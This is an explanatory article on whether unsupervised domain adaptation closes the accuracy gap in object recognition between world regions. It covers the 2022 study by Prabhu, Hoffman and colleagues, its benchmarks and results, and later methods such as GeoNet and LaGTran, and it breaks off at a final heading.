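# Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone? The study by Viraj Prabhu, Judy Hoffman and colleagues

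## Why does image recognition work worse in some parts of the world, and how might domain adaptation help?

Object recognition is the task of naming the things in a photograph. People label many images with words such as "soap" or "toothbrush", and training adjusts the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions match the labels. Photo albums, image search and aids for people with impaired sight all use the technique. It works less well on photographs from places that the training images leave out, which in practice are mostly the poorer parts of the world.

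Domain adaptation is a group of methods for fitting a trained model to a new kind of image. Unsupervised domain adaptation needs photographs from the new setting but no labels for them, so it could help in regions where labeled photographs are lacking. In *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?*, Prabhu, Selvaraju and colleagues (2022) tested this approach and found that the standard methods closed only a small part of the accuracy gap between regions.

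Viraj Prabhu was a doctoral student of Judy Hoffman at Georgia Tech during the study, and did part of the work as an intern at Salesforce Research with Nikhil Naik. Ramprasaath Selvaraju also worked on the study at Salesforce, and had moved to Artera AI by the time it was published. Prabhu finished his doctorate in December 2023 and is now a research scientist at Salesforce Research, where he works on digital agents. Hoffman moved to the University of California, Irvine, in January 2026, and UC Irvine's *Our people* page lists her as co-director of its machine learning center. She says her aim is AI systems that "reliably benefit a diverse set of people and applications".

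In *Faculty Member Earns NSF CAREER Award for Computer Vision and AI Research*, Georgia Tech's announcement of her five-year grant, Hoffman said that vision "systems today are brittle" because so much depends on the initial phase of learning. She wanted systems that "adapt on their own if they need to". Her example was a self-driving car in a new city, where the street signs look different. A model that has learned from American kitchens faces much the same problem with a kitchen in Burkina Faso.

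### The accuracy gap and its proposed causes

The evidence for the gap comes from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from the Gapminder project. The project had photographers record the same everyday things in homes around the world, to show how people live at different incomes and to undo stereotypes about countries. Each photograph is labelled with a category, a country and the household's monthly consumption in dollars, adjusted for purchasing power.

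In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues tested six recognition systems on these photographs. Five were commercial cloud services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and the sixth was a model trained only on public data. The photographs came from 264 homes in 54 countries, and the researchers kept 117 categories after dropping abstract ones such as "most loved item". Each system gave its five best guesses for a photograph, and human annotators judged whether any matched the true category.

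Accuracy rose with household income in all six systems. It was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those above $3,500. Differences between countries could be wider. Amazon's service was about 15 points more accurate on photographs from the United States than on those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. For a photograph of soap in a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month, Microsoft's five guesses were food, cheese, bread, cake and sandwich. For one of spices in a Philippine home, Amazon's were beverage, beer, alcohol, drink and bottle.

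According to DeVries and colleagues, such errors occur because objects of the same category look different from place to place and appear in different surroundings, as when toothbrushes are kept in a home without a bathroom. The team proposed two underlying causes, both in how researchers gather training images.

One reason is that the large public image collections contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) examined two of the most widely used collections, ImageNet and Open Images. Among the images whose country they could establish, about 45% in ImageNet and 32% in Open Images came from the United States, while China and India each supplied roughly 1 to 2%. When they showed pictures of Indian bridegrooms to a model trained on ImageNet, it was prone to label them as chain mail.

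The other proposed cause is language. Collectors usually start with a list of English nouns and search the web for images with those tags. Searching the photo site Flickr for the Hindi word for "wedding" returns visibly different weddings from searching for the English word, and some things have no English name.

Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from maps and search results. DeVries and colleagues did not retrain a system on better balanced images to see how much of the gap would close. Part of the gap may also come from the test itself. Dollar Street labels a few objects by their function, so "refrigerators" can mean the pots and pans that a poor household uses to keep things cool. A system that labels such an image "pot" has arguably recognised the object. The annotators also all lived in the United States, though the researchers judged that this had very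 little effect on the results.

### Labels from one region, photographs from another

The obvious solution is to collect labelled photographs everywhere, but this is expensive. Hoffman and Prabhu (2022), in the conference tutorial *Responsible CV*, put the cost of annotating a street scene in full detail at $10 to $12 an image. Naming one object in a picture takes far less work, but someone has to do it for every category in every region, and that person should be familiar with local objects. Unlabelled photographs are much easier to get, since phones and websites supply them in bulk.

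The *source domain* is the set of labelled images a model learns from, which here come from richer or better photographed regions. The *target domain* is the set of images from the regions where people will use the model. In *unsupervised domain adaptation*, or UDA, researchers train the model further on both labelled source images and unlabelled target images to raise its accuracy on the target.

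Comparing the adapted model with two others shows how much adaptation has helped. A *source-only model* is trained on labelled source images without adaptation. A *target oracle* is trained on labelled target images, which UDA tries to do without, and serves as a practical upper bound. If the source-only model scores 50% on the target and the oracle 70%, an adapted model that scores 55% has closed a quarter of the gap.

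Unlabelled images reveal what the target looks like but not which object is which. Without some further assumption, therefore, no method can guarantee accuracy on the target, as Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, point out. A classical result, which Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, set out and criticise, makes it clear where the assumption enters. Leaving aside a term that shrinks as the number of images grows, it reads:

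target error ≤ source error + distance between the domains + λ

Here λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of the chosen type could reach on the two domains. Researchers can measure the source error from the source labels and estimate the distance from unlabelled images, but they would need target labels to measure λ. Many adaptation methods reduce the source error and the distance, and their designers hope that λ stays small.

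### How the methods work

An image classifier has a feature extractor, which turns a photograph into a list of numbers called features, and a final layer, which uses them to predict the category. If source and target photographs produce the same distribution of features, a final layer that works on the source has a good chance of working on the target.

The simplest way to bring the distributions together is to match their averages. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Domain Confusion*, did this with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. At each training step, the network processes a batch of source images and a batch of target images, and the program measures the distance between the average features of the two batches. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the classification error on the source images plus the squared distance multiplied by a constant. If the constant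 is too small, the distance term has no effect. If it is too large, all images end up with nearly the same features, and the network has trouble telling the categories apart. On a standard test with office objects, using Amazon pictures as the source and webcam pictures as the target, the method reached 59.4% accuracy without target labels, compared with 52.2% for the best earlier method.

Two distributions can have the same average and still differ, for instance in their spread. In *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, Long, Cao and colleagues (2015) therefore compared averages after transforming the features mathematically (with a kernel embedding) so that the averages are equal only if the whole distributions are. They also matched the last three layers of the network, whereas Tzeng and colleagues had matched one. This is the MMD method that Prabhu and colleagues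 cite for their test on geography.

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, replaced the fixed distance with a learned one. Their domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) adds a domain classifier that predicts from an image's features whether the image came from the source or the target. Training adjusts the domain classifier's weights to improve this prediction, while also adjusting the feature extractor's weights to make the prediction worse and keep the source categories easy to tell apart.

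Ganin and Lempitsky made both happen in one ordinary training run by adding a layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. A network learns by passing a correction signal backwards from its output, and this layer reverses the signal's sign. A correction that would have made the domains easier to separate therefore makes them harder to separate. Once a well-trained domain classifier does no better than guessing, it can't tell the two sets of features apart.

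Self-training uses the model's predictions instead of distances. The source-only model predicts a category for each target photograph, and further training treats that prediction, known as a pseudo-label, as if it were true. In 2022, Prabhu and colleagues used a simple version called *selective self-training*, or SST. It keeps only the target images on which the model is at least 90% confident, evens out how often each pseudo-labelled category appears, and trains on these images alongside the labelled source images. This can extend what the model has learned to the new region if its initial predictions are mostly right, but it reinforces its errors if they are wrong. For example, if the model labels Nepalese soap as cheese with 95% confidence, SST trains it to keep doing so.

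Prabhu and Hoffman had already designed a method to counter that problem. In *SENTRY*, Prabhu, Khare and colleagues (2020) argue that a model's confidence in a new domain is often a poor guide to its accuracy. SENTRY instead checks whether each prediction is stable. It makes several copies of each target photograph, randomly altered in ways that should not change the category, and compares the model's predictions for the copies with its prediction for the original. Training then raises the model's confidence on that image if most of the copies' predictions match the original's, and lowers it if most do not. (The 2022 paper's one-sentence description of SENTRY reverses the two directions.) Raising confidence means lowering the prediction's entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the categories.

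SENTRY beat the best earlier methods on 27 of 31 domain shifts. Hoffman and Prabhu report that on twelve shifts among photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches, it raised average accuracy from 66.8% without adaptation to 81.4%. Those results made geography a reasonable thing to try next. However, a model may make the same mistake on every altered copy of an image, such as labeling soap as cheese because the two look alike.

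### What happens when the categories come in different proportions

MMD and DANN have a known weakness under *label shift*, a difference between domains in how common each category is. Suppose half the source images show bicycles and half show cars, while 80% of the target images show bicycles and 20% show cars. If adaptation succeeds completely, the features have the same distribution in both domains. Because the final layer is also the same, it must predict "bicycle" for the same share of images in each domain.

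If that share is 50%, the model can be perfect on the source, but it labels at least 30 of every 100 target images as cars when they are bicycles. If the share is 80%, it can be perfect on the target but mislabels at least 30 of every 100 source images. At 65%, the error rate is at least 15% on each. For any predicted share p, the source error is at least the difference between p and 50%, and the target error is at least the difference between p and 80%, so the two errors add up to at least 30 percentage points.

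Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved the general rule in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, which studies fairness between groups of people. If a two-class classifier makes positive predictions at the same rate for both groups, its error rates on the two groups add up to at least the difference between the shares of each group that are actually positive. The same proof applies when the groups are domains.

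In domain adaptation, nearly all of the 30 points of error fall on the target, because the labels all come from the source and training drives the source error towards zero. Wu and colleagues make the same argument with an example in which cats and dogs split 50/50 in the source and 75/25 in the target. A model with perfect source accuracy and perfectly matched features can then reach at most 75% accuracy on the target.

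Real training never matches features perfectly, so the full penalty is a limiting case. Zhao and colleagues proved a bound that also covers partial matches. It is much looser, at about 4 points in the bicycle example even for a perfect match. But it also rises as the match gets closer. They saw this pattern when they ran DANN on collections of digit images with different label shares. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving.

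Matching features can fail even when both domains have the same share of each category. Zhao and colleagues constructed two domains, each split evenly between two categories, on which one simple classifier makes no errors. They then matched the features perfectly, but paired each source category with the opposite target category. Any classifier that makes no errors on those source features gets every target image wrong. The matching reduced the distance between the domains to zero but raised λ, which nobody can measure without target labels, from 0 to 1.

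Wu and colleagues deal with label shift by loosening the requirement that the source and target feature distributions match. They require only that the density of target features nowhere exceed a fixed multiple of the density of source features. In the bicycle example, a multiple of 1.6 (80 divided by 50) is enough to allow a perfect classifier. Self-training does not require the two domains to have similar shares of each class, which is one reason Hoffman and Prabhu gave for using it. But it does require a source-only model whose predictions are mostly right on the target images it selects for training.

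## How did the authors test adaptation, and how much of the gap did it close?

To test adaptation across regions, Prabhu and colleagues needed labelled photographs from both the source and the target. They needed the target labels to train the oracle and score the models. They made two benchmarks from existing collections: Dollar Street-DA from Dollar Street, and GeoYFCC-DA from pictures on Flickr. ("DA" stands for domain adaptation.)

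### The two benchmarks

For Dollar Street-DA, the team downloaded Dollar Street images in 128 categories. They dropped categories that were too broad, such as "agriculture lands", or too subjective, such as "things I dream of having", and any with fewer than 50 images. They then removed duplicates and merged near-identical categories, such as "plates" and "plates of food". This left 58 categories, with images from 60 countries. The 2,930 images from North America and Europe form the source, and the 8,813 from Africa, Asia and South America form the target. The source averages only about 50 images per category, which is very few for training a neural network.

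GeoYFCC-DA is a small part of GeoYFCC, which Dubey, Ramanathan and colleagues (2021) assembled in *Adaptive Methods for Real-World Domain Generalization*. GeoYFCC has 1,147,059 Flickr images from 62 countries in 1,261 categories. The mix of categories varies widely between countries. For example, "temple" is the most common category in the Cambodian images but is rare in the American ones.

A program labeled the GeoYFCC images, and no person checked the labels. The program assigned an image to a category whenever one of the photographer's tags matched the category's name. This takes little work, but a tag such as "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and some tags refer to things that are not in the picture.

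Prabhu and colleagues found many wrong labels and removed the worst categories in two steps. They first trained a network on the source images and kept only the categories in which it classified more than 25% of held-out images correctly. They then looked through 100 random examples for the remaining categories and dropped those with many wrong labels.

The benchmark has 68 categories, many of them outdoor subjects such as volcanoes, bridges, statues and kayaks. The source set has 24,100 images from North America, and the target set has 59,400 from Asia, South America and Australia. Because the target includes Australia and leaves out Africa, the benchmark tests the effect of geography more than the effect of poverty.

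### Accuracy before and after adaptation

All the models are versions of ResNet50, a widely used image network with 50 layers. The researchers held out 10% of the source images and 20% of the target images for testing. They trained the source-only model on the remaining source images and the oracle on the remaining target images. Each adaptation method started from a model already trained for 50 passes through the labelled source images. The researchers then trained it for another 100 passes on Dollar Street-DA, or 40 on GeoYFCC-DA, using the labelled source images and all the target images without their labels.

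The score is accuracy on the held-out target images, calculated for each category and then averaged, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. On Dollar Street-DA, the researchers ran everything three times, and the table gives the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Model | Dollar Street-DA: accuracy (%) | Share of gap closed | GeoYFCC-DA: accuracy (%) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
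| Source-only | 54.66 ± 0.62 | 0% | 42.88 | 0% |
| MMD | 55.77 ± 0.75 | 8% | 43.53 | 5% |
| DANN | 54.80 ± 0.38 | 1% | 42.64 | −2% |
| SENTRY | 55.73 ± 0.34 | 8% | 42.58 | −2% |
| SST | 58.71 ± 0.53 | 31% | 45.22 | 17% |
| Target oracle | 67.73 ± 0.30 | 100% | 56.78 | 100% |

The gap between the source-only model and the oracle is 13.07 percentage points on Dollar Street-DA and 13.90 on GeoYFCC-DA. SST, the simple form of self-training, closed 31% of the gap on Dollar Street-DA (4.05 points) and 17% on GeoYFCC-DA (2.34 points). The other three methods closed less than 10% on both benchmarks, and DANN and SENTRY scored slightly below the source-only model on GeoYFCC-DA. SST's gain on Dollar Street-DA is several times the variation between runs. With only three runs each, MMD's and SENTRY's gains of about one point are hard to distinguish from chance.

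Oddly, SST beat SENTRY, the more careful form of self-training. SENTRY had also gained about 15 points on average on MiniDomainNet, the earlier test with photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches. Hoffman and Prabhu presented that result in their 2022 tutorial and later showed a slide on geography with the words "Off-the-shelf Unsupervised DA methods don't work!"

Similarly, DANN gained almost nothing across regions, but Prabhu and colleagues list a 7.7-point gain for it on MiniDomainNet in the SENTRY paper. MMD gained only 0.3 points on MiniDomainNet, so its weak result across regions may have little to do with geography.

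These gains are not directly comparable. MiniDomainNet has 40 common categories and a higher starting accuracy, and the SENTRY paper reports no oracle for it, so nobody can calculate what share of the gap the 15 points closed. The kind of change also differs. A painting of a dog usually shows a familiar kind of dog in an unfamiliar style, while a photograph of a kitchen in another region may show a kind of stove that appears nowhere in the source images.

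SENTRY's accuracy also depends a good deal on the quality of its check for stable predictions. On the shift from clip art to sketches, between 75% and 80% of the predictions that passed the check were correct. When the researchers used the true labels in place of the check, accuracy rose from 79.5% to 86.3%. They did not report how often the check was right across regions, which might have explained why SENTRY gained so little there.

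Dubey and colleagues had already found a similar result on the full GeoYFCC, in a harder setting where the network cannot train on images from the new countries. A network with ordinary training reached 22.4% accuracy on new countries. Two methods that match features between the training countries, one of them a form of MMD, reached 21.8%. Their own method, which gives the network a summary of a country's unlabelled images as an extra input, reached 23.4%.

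### Weak points in the comparison

The oracle trained on far more labelled images than the source-only model. It had about 7,050 on Dollar Street-DA, compared with about 2,640, and about 47,500 on GeoYFCC-DA, compared with 21,700. More labels usually improve a model wherever the images come from, so part of the gap may come from the oracle's larger training set.

A second oracle, trained on only 2,640 target images, would have separated the two effects. If it had scored, say, 62%, the gap due to region would be 7.3 points, and SST would have closed 55% of it. The full oracle is still useful to anyone deciding whether to label a large set of target images, but comparing models with it probably overstates the accuracy lost because of region alone. The researchers also held out source images for testing but did not report the source-only model's accuracy on them, so it is unclear how well that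 model worked in its own region.

Unlike the other models, SST and SENTRY used a final layer that scales each image's features to the same length and makes the predicted probabilities more extreme. The comparison has no source-only model with this layer, so some of SST's gain may come from the layer rather than from self-training. SENTRY had the same layer but gained only about one point on Dollar Street-DA. This suggests that the layer accounts for a small part of SST's gain, unless SENTRY's training cancelled out a larger benefit.

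SST and SENTRY balanced the categories in both the source and the target, using pseudo-labels for the target. For MMD and DANN, the researchers balanced only the source, so label shift could still hurt the performance of both methods.

Prabhu and colleagues reported no repeat runs for GeoYFCC-DA. Its test set has about 11,900 images, so a different random choice of test images would typically move a score by around half a point. DANN and SENTRY scored only 0.2 and 0.3 points below the source-only model, so these results are not evidence that either method hurt or helped.

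DANN might have done better with more careful tuning. Dubey and colleagues could not get it to work on GeoYFCC with the recommended settings from a standard software package, and left it out of their results. Prabhu and colleagues describe one set of optimiser settings for all their methods. But someone without target labels cannot directly check which settings work best on the target, so results with ordinary settings are close to what a real user could expect.

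The researchers trained the methods on all the target images, including the test images without their labels. This favoured adaptation, because the methods could adjust to the same photographs on which they were scored. A model in real use would have to classify new photographs and would probably do slightly worse. The negative result is stronger because the methods achieved so little even with this advantage.

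### Why adaptation may have fallen short

SST did worse than the oracle in most categories. On Dollar Street-DA the largest shortfalls were for sofas, toilet paper and steam exits, and on GeoYFCC-DA for hats, reefs and cabs. Prabhu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to two differences between regions that earlier adaptation research had not studied in this setting.

*Context shift* is a difference between domains in a category's surroundings. Most toothbrushes in the Dollar Street-DA source are in bathrooms, while those in the target are in much more varied places, such as on walls and roofs. In GeoYFCC-DA, basketball games may be mainly indoors in one domain and outdoors in the other. A network that has learned to recognise toothbrushes partly from tiles and taps loses those clues in photos taken elsewhere.

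To look for such errors, the team used Grad-CAM, a technique Selvaraju had developed with other colleagues. It makes a heat map of the parts of an image that contributed most to the predicted category. In most of the errors the team examined, the object was in surroundings uncommon in the source data, and the heat map was brightest on the background.

These examples are good evidence that context causes some errors, but the team did not count how many. They also did not report how often the heat map falls on the background when the model is right, so we can't compare the two cases. A more direct test would be to paste the same toothbrush onto different backgrounds and see whether the prediction changes.

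*Subpopulation shift* is a difference in the mix of varieties within a category. For example, "cleaning equipment" includes vacuum cleaners and brooms, and brooms are much more common in the target.

Suppose, for example, that a model recognises 90% of vacuum cleaners and 50% of brooms as cleaning equipment. In a region where 70% of the photographs in the category show vacuum cleaners and 30% show brooms, its accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%. In a region with 20% vacuum cleaners and 80% brooms, it is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%. The 20-point drop comes entirely from the different mix of objects, because the vacuum cleaners and brooms themselves look the same in both regions.

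The standard methods may do little about this. SST trains on confident predictions, and in the example these would probably be mostly for vacuum cleaners, which the model already recognises.

MMD or DANN would have to give 50 of every 100 target images, all of them brooms, the features of vacuum cleaners to match the source mix in this category. That would do no harm, since both have the same label. But the training could instead give the brooms the features of another category, such as tools.

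Neither collection has labels for varieties, so the researchers estimated them. For each category, they extracted features from all the source and target images with a network trained on ImageNet, then grouped images with similar features into clusters. For cleaning equipment, the clusters corresponded roughly to brooms, vacuum cleaners, mops and miscellaneous items.

The team then used the Wasserstein distance to compare each cluster's share of the source images with its share of the target images. This distance measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. As a check, they repeated the comparison with images divided at random into two domains of the same sizes. The average distance was much larger for the real regions than for the random groups.

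SST also tended to fall further behind the oracle in categories with a larger distance. The correlation was 0.44 for the 40 Dollar Street-DA categories with the largest shifts and 0.39 on GeoYFCC-DA. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one.) Squaring these correlations shows that 19% and 15% of the variation between categories goes along with subpopulation shift. The rest has to do with other factors, including chance.

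The estimate is also imprecise. With 40 categories, a measured correlation of 0.44 is compatible with a true value between about 0.15 and 0.66. The researchers did not report the correlation for all 58 categories.

For this calculation, they averaged the accuracy over the clusters in each category. This gives every cluster the same weight, so the mix no longer matters and the result in the invented example is 70% for both regions. The correlations must then come from something other than the change of mix itself. A likely explanation is that the model recognises brooms badly because it saw few in training, while the oracle saw many.

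Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) found a stronger relationship with a similar measure in *OT on the Map*. They trained a model on each country's images, tested it on other countries, and measured how much less accurate it was than a model trained on the test country's own images. They then compared this loss with the distance between the two countries' image features. On GeoYFCC, the rank correlation, which compares orderings, was 0.71, and feature distance accounted for 51% of the variation in the loss. Geographical distance alone gave a correlation of 0.42. On GeoDE, which has similar numbers of images for each category and region, the correlation for feature distance was 0.34, and feature distance accounted for 19% of the variation.

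These figures compare pairs of countries, while those of Prabhu and colleagues compare categories. The distance Zhang and colleagues used also reflects every difference between two sets of images, including how common each category is. Category frequencies vary widely between countries in GeoYFCC and much less in GeoDE, which may be one reason the relationship is weaker in GeoDE. Zhang and colleagues used each country as both source and target, so the locally trained models had no overall advantage in the number of images. The losses are therefore a sign that region matters apart from data size.

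The clusters may partly reflect backgrounds, which makes it harder to say which difference between regions matters most. The ImageNet features describe the whole picture, so a cluster of toothbrush images may share a bathroom setting rather than a type of toothbrush. Prabhu and colleagues also define subpopulation shift broadly, as any difference between domains in the distribution of images within a category. That includes a change of background alone, or a difference in how brooms of the same kind look. The team acknowledges that it had to infer the varieties because there were no human labels for them. With human labels for both varieties and backgrounds, researchers could measure the effect of each separately.

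Prabhu and colleagues also did not address differences in what a category means, as when people in one country call something a chair and people in another call it a sofa. Sofas had the largest shortfall on Dollar Street-DA, but the researchers did not test whether these differences caused it.

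## Have later methods closed the gap between regions?

Since 2022, researchers have tried many more adaptation methods on a much larger set of photographs. Methods that use only images have still gained little, while larger gains have come from better starting models and from the text that people attach to their pictures.

### A larger test between the United States and Asia

In *GeoNet*, Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023) compared the two regions using Flickr photographs with known locations. Their collection has three parts. GeoPlaces, for recognising scenes such as kitchens and castles, has about 410,000 images in 205 categories. GeoImNet, for objects, has about 250,000 images in 600 categories. GeoUniDA is for cases where the regions' categories only partly overlap, with 62 shared and 138 unique to each region. By comparison, GeoYFCC-DA, the larger of the 2022 benchmarks, has 83,500 images.

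A ResNet50 trained on American scenes correctly classified 56.4% of American test images but 36.3% of Asian ones. On a smaller set of African scenes, it reached 32.2%. For objects, accuracy fell almost as much, from 56.4% on American images to 37.0% on Asian ones.

Target oracles trained on Asian images scored 49.6% on Asian scenes and 60.4% on Asian objects, which is 13.4 and 23.4 points higher than the source-only models. In the 2022 study, part of the gap could have come from the oracle's larger training set. That can't explain the gap on GeoImNet, where the oracle had fewer training images (68,722) than the source-only model (154,908).

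### Context, design and label frequency

Kalluri and colleagues split the difference between regions into three parts. They treat an image x of category y as a background b and a foreground f, and write the distribution of images and labels as:

P(x, y) = P(b | y) × P(f | y) × P(y)

Context shift is a change in the first factor, which describes the surroundings in which a category appears. Design shift is a change in the second, which describes what the objects look like, as when candles or castles have different shapes in the two regions. Label shift is a change in the third, which is how common each category is.

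The formula assumes that, within a category, an object's appearance is independent of its background. This is doubtful, since a pot over an open fire probably looks different from one on an electric cooker. But the split lets the team remove one part and see what is left.

They removed most of the label shift by excluding about a quarter of the categories, which had too few images, and keeping 200 to 300 images in each of the others. The drop in accuracy from American to Asian images shrank from 20.1 to 12.9 points for scenes, and from 19.4 to 15.4 for objects. For objects, though, nearly all of the change came from lower accuracy on American images, and accuracy on Asian images rose by only 0.3 points. This balancing also changed the categories and the amount of training data, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much label shift matters.

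The team has no similar figures for context and design, but they found that accuracy fell more for equipment such as brooms and sewing machines, whose design varies, than for food, which varies little in design or setting. Heat maps of individual errors showed problems with both context and design. The model labeled an Asian kitchen an art studio when it relied on the background, and it labeled an oil lamp a bouquet even though it relied on the lamp itself.

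Kalluri and colleagues disagree with Prabhu and colleagues about context. In their reading, the 2022 study treats context as irrelevant to the category, and so as something a model should learn to ignore. In scene recognition, the surroundings are part of what the model has to recognise, since walls and floors are evidence that a room is a living room. Both positions make sense for their own task, because a toothbrush on a roof is still a toothbrush, but a method that taught a network to ignore backgrounds might well make it worse at recognising living rooms.

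### Adaptation with images alone

The GeoNet team tried eight adaptation methods, using the settings each method's designers recommend. None performed as well as the source-only model in either direction between the regions, for scenes or objects.

MemSAC, which draws on a memory of earlier images, was the best adaptation method from the United States to Asia, but it still did worse than the source-only model, which was trained without adaptation. It scored 34.7% on scenes, 1.6 points lower, and 36.7% on objects, 0.3 points lower. DANN scored 29.6% on scenes, widening the gap between regions by 50%. The same methods made large gains on DomainNet, a standard test of changes in artistic style.

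Label shift may be one reason for the losses. Running the eight methods on the balanced images would test this. Selective self-training, which had done best in 2022, was not among the eight.

Other tests had similar results. For a small student project, *Classification for everyone* (2023), Jindal, Singh and Gadgil tried adversarial adaptation on Dollar Street, from homes with incomes above $600 a month to poorer ones. They found the results disappointing and suggested that the difference between the two groups was too large for the method. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) tested eight other adaptation methods on a different task, finding shadows in aerial images of unfamiliar cities. With six of the methods, models lost more accuracy on average in a new city than they did without adaptation.

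### Better starting models

Developers now pre-train most image models on a large general collection, then fine-tune them, or train them further, on the task itself. Kalluri and colleagues tested whether this closes the gap between regions. They used several networks and types of pre-training, including a model pre-trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images and CLIP, which learned to match 400 million images with their text. They fine-tuned each model on American images, tested it on Asian ones, and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on Asian images.

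Pre-training on billions of images raised accuracy in Asia, but a large gap to the oracle remained. Fine-tuning on American images can weaken what a model has learned about other places, so the gap does not prove that the models learned too little about Asia in pre-training.

*UDA-Bench* (Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker, 2024) compared five networks of similar size on GeoPlaces without domain adaptation. Accuracy on Asian scenes ranged from 36.1% for ResNet50 to 42.5% for the best newer network. Accuracy on American scenes rose by about as much, so the gap stayed at 20 to 21 points for all five.

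They also found that, on benchmarks with other kinds of shift, adaptation helps less when the network is better. In adapting from photographs to clip art, the best method improved on the source-only model's accuracy by 20% with ResNet50 but by only 7% with a newer network. Removing three quarters of the unlabelled target images lowered accuracy by about one point. If the same is true across regions, collecting many more unlabelled photographs would improve these methods' accuracy only slightly.

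A public competition on GeoNet in 2023 makes it possible to separate the gain from a better starting model from the gain from adaptation. Sheng, Wang and Liang (2023), in *Self-training solutions for the ICCV 2023 GeoNet Challenge*, reported their scores both before and after adaptation:

| Task | Challenge baseline | Team's model before adaptation | After self-training | Gain from self-training |
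|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (GeoImNet) | 49.65 | 63.31 | 64.49 | 1.18 |
| Scenes (GeoPlaces) | 41.60 | 50.24 | 51.23 | 0.99 |
| Some categories unknown (GeoUniDA) | 53.59 | 70.24 | 74.43 | 4.19 |

The first two rows give the percentage of images whose correct category was among the model's top three guesses. The third gives the H-score, an average that is high only if the model both recognises the shared categories and detects objects that belong to none of them.

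The unadapted model was already about 14 points above the baseline for objects and about 9 points above it for scenes, and self-training added about one point more. The team used a newer type of network, showed it rare categories more often and made other changes to the training. They did not test these changes one at a time, so we can't tell which mattered most.

Self-training used only the trained model and unlabelled Asian images. For objects, the team labelled each image with the category whose typical features were closest to the image's own. For scenes, the model's top prediction was often wrong, so they trained on its top two, with more weight on the first.

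Adaptation helped more when some categories were unknown. In that setting, training raised the model's confidence on images where it was already fairly high and lowered it on the rest. A likely reason for the larger gain is that the model can be scored as correct for labeling an unfamiliar object "unknown", without identifying it.

### Captions as a source of labels

Kalluri, Majumder and Chandraker (2024), in *Tell, Don't Show!*, used the text that people post with their photographs, having noticed that words differ less between regions than images do. An image classifier trained on American photographs lost 17.1 points of accuracy on Asian photographs, while a text classifier trained on the American captions lost 9.5 points on the Asian captions.

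Their method, LaGTran, first trains a small language model to predict the category of each American photograph from its caption, tags and other text. This text classifier then predicts a category for each Asian photograph from its text, and that category becomes the photograph's pseudo-label. Finally, an image model is trained on equal numbers of American photographs with their true labels and Asian photographs with their pseudo-labels. After training, the image model needs only the photograph.

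The table compares LaGTran with other methods, including a later one called TRUST. The first two columns of figures are for models that learn from American labels and are tested on Asian images. The last column is an average that also includes models that learn from Asian labels and are tested on American images.

| Method | What it uses from the target region | Asian objects (%) | Asian scenes (%) | Average of all four transfers (%) |
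|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | Nothing | 52.46 | 44.90 | 46.53 |
| PMTrans, the best image-only adaptation | Images | 56.76 | 46.18 | 50.22 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on the source | Nothing | 57.79 | 48.91 | 55.42 |
| TextMatch | Images and text | 49.68 | 53.06 | 51.92 |
| LaGTran | Images and text | 63.67 | 56.14 | 60.24 |
| TRUST | Images and text | 65.77 | 59.89 | 63.20 |

LaGTran raised average accuracy by 13.7 points, compared with 3.7 for PMTrans. These models use a vision transformer, a newer network than ResNet50. With this network, image-only adaptation looks a little better than it did in 2023. Several methods now beat the source-only model on Asian objects, but PMTrans was the only one of the six image-only methods to beat it on Asian scenes, by 1.3 points.

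The Asian images are not entirely unlabelled, however. To collect the Asian training images for GeoPlaces, the GeoNet team searched Flickr for the category names in English and six other languages. They kept a photograph if its tags matched exactly one category, and used that category as its label. LaGTran's text classifier uses the same tags as input, so the text for these images usually contains the correct category. The GeoImNet images also come from Flickr searches for category names, so their text probably names the category in many cases too.

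To check whether the text alone was enough, Kalluri and colleagues tested TextMatch, which gives each Asian photograph the category whose name is closest in meaning to the photograph's text, without learning from American captions. It then trains an image model the same way LaGTran does. Its average was 8.3 points below LaGTran's, and a version that compared short phrases did slightly worse.

The averages don't show how much the results differed between the two tasks. On Asian scenes, where the training labels came from tags, TextMatch gained 8.2 points over the source-only model, almost three quarters of LaGTran's gain. On Asian objects, it scored 2.8 points below the source-only model, while LaGTran gained 11.2.

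TextMatch is also a fairly weak check. It compares the overall meaning of a text with each category name, so unrelated words can mislead it. A search for exact category names in all seven languages would recover almost all of the training labels for Asian scenes, because the team assigned them that way. LaGTran's text classifier may have learned to do something similar.

Still, the improvement in image recognition is real, because the final model takes only the photograph as input and people had labelled or checked the Asian test images. Where people caption their photographs, the captions are a practical source of cheap, imperfect labels for the target region, which the 2022 methods did not have. LaGTran beat PMTrans on GeoNet even with text for only 20% of the images.

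The method would be harder to use on the 2022 benchmarks. The labels in GeoYFCC-DA, including those of its test images, come from tags, so a text classifier that used the tags would have access to the correct answers. Dollar Street's photographs come from the project's own photographers rather than from people posting captions online. A captioning program could write the text instead. Kalluri and colleagues did this for DomainNet, where LaGTran beat PMTrans by 2.8 points, much less than the 10 points on GeoNet. For Dollar Street, a captioning program might also make the same mistakes that adaptation is supposed to fix.

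Flickr also covers Asia unevenly. Most of GeoNet's Asian images come from Japan, India, South Korea, China and Taiwan, so the results provide little evidence about the poorest countries.

### Using captions more carefully

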